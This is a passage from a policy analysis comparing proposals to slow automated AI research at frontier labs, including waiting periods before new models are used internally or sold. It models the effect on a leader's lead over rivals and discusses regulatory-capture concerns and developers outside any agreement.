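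IFP thinks "pacing" is too vague and proposes a conditional version. Regulators would first set a threshold that defines which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm. They would encourage any developer that crossed it to move staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP stresses that progress could still be much faster than today. Its plan includes a consortium to develop ways of checking what developers are doing, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify how it is used.

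IFP's two uses for the freed resources affect spillover differently. Moving chips to safety research gets more alignment work done without helping rivals much. Using them to serve customers makes powerful models cheaper and more available, including to developers that haven't accepted any limits. This matters less if every frontier developer is under the same rules, because none of them can use the extra help for forbidden research.

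In November 2026, the second part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed more specifically that a frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Unlike restrictions on sales, this wait would slow the developer itself. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

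At present speeds, a developer that spends 90 days using a model one quarter older would work 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, instead of 1.8, and lose about ten days of progress. Testers would get three months to examine the new model. With the forecast figures for February 2029, the developer would lose about 2.7 months over the same wait, so the rule would slow developers most when their models had become most useful for research.

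The table compares the proposals, assuming developers follow each one for every model. Without AI, the leader would need 24 months and the rival 30. The newest model gives a speed-up of 1.8, one a quarter older gives 1.6, and one two quarters older gives 1.3.

| Policy | Leader arrives (months) | Rival arrives (months) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader sells each model a quarter late | 13.3 | 18.8 | 5.4 |
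| Leader sells each model two quarters late | 13.3 | 23.1 | 9.7 |
| Leader shares each model at once | 13.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Leader waits a quarter, then rival waits another | 15.0 | 23.1 | 8.1 |
| Leader waits a quarter, rival doesn't wait | 15.0 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

The last two rows show why it matters whom the wait covers. If the leader sells a new model while still waiting to use it for its own research, a rival's engineers could start using it first. The rule would therefore have to cover customers' AI research too. A government could delay sales until the wait is over, or require classifiers for AI research during the wait, despite their weaknesses. When the wait applies to both the leader and its customers, the first dangerous system arrives later, and the leader still has more time to spare than under ordinary sales.

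David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies are shaping rules to protect themselves from competition. This is a reasonable worry about parts of the plan. Outside tests and compulsory risk assessments cost a small developer more, relative to its size, than Anthropic, and Anthropic would benefit if fewer competitors reached the frontier. The objection is weaker against the wait, which would fall mostly on the leaders because it would bind a company only when it had a much stronger model. IFP suggests a useful test for any such rule, whether it systematically puts more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

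### Developers outside an agreement

A US law wouldn't bind a laboratory in China, and an agreement between the two countries still wouldn't stop someone with open weights and enough chips. US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. The size of this problem depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the developers outside it are.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. At 2026 speeds, waiting a quarter with every new model delays the leader in the table by 1.7 months over the whole period, well within a seven-month lead. At the speeds forecast for 2029, each wait would use up about 2.7 months, so the leader could wait only twice before an outsider drew close. After that, the leader would need an agreement with the outsider or a way to slow it down.

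IFP therefore combines pacing with measures to lengthen the American lead, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and more help against distillation. It also wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare joint guidelines and verification methods. These aims conflict somewhat, since China may see the chip controls as evidence that the real goal is to keep it behind.

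Access to the strongest models could encourage developers to join an agreement that requires the wait and outside checks. Those that joined could buy the models for permitted work, while those that refused would have to rely on open weights, distillation and their own research. This resembles Stafford and Trager's pact between a leader and a laggard. It would need a basis in law, since competition rules make it risky for developers to agree privately to refuse sales. The offer would appeal most to a developer that is well behind, because one that had nearly caught up would have little need for the models and a good deal to lose by waiting.
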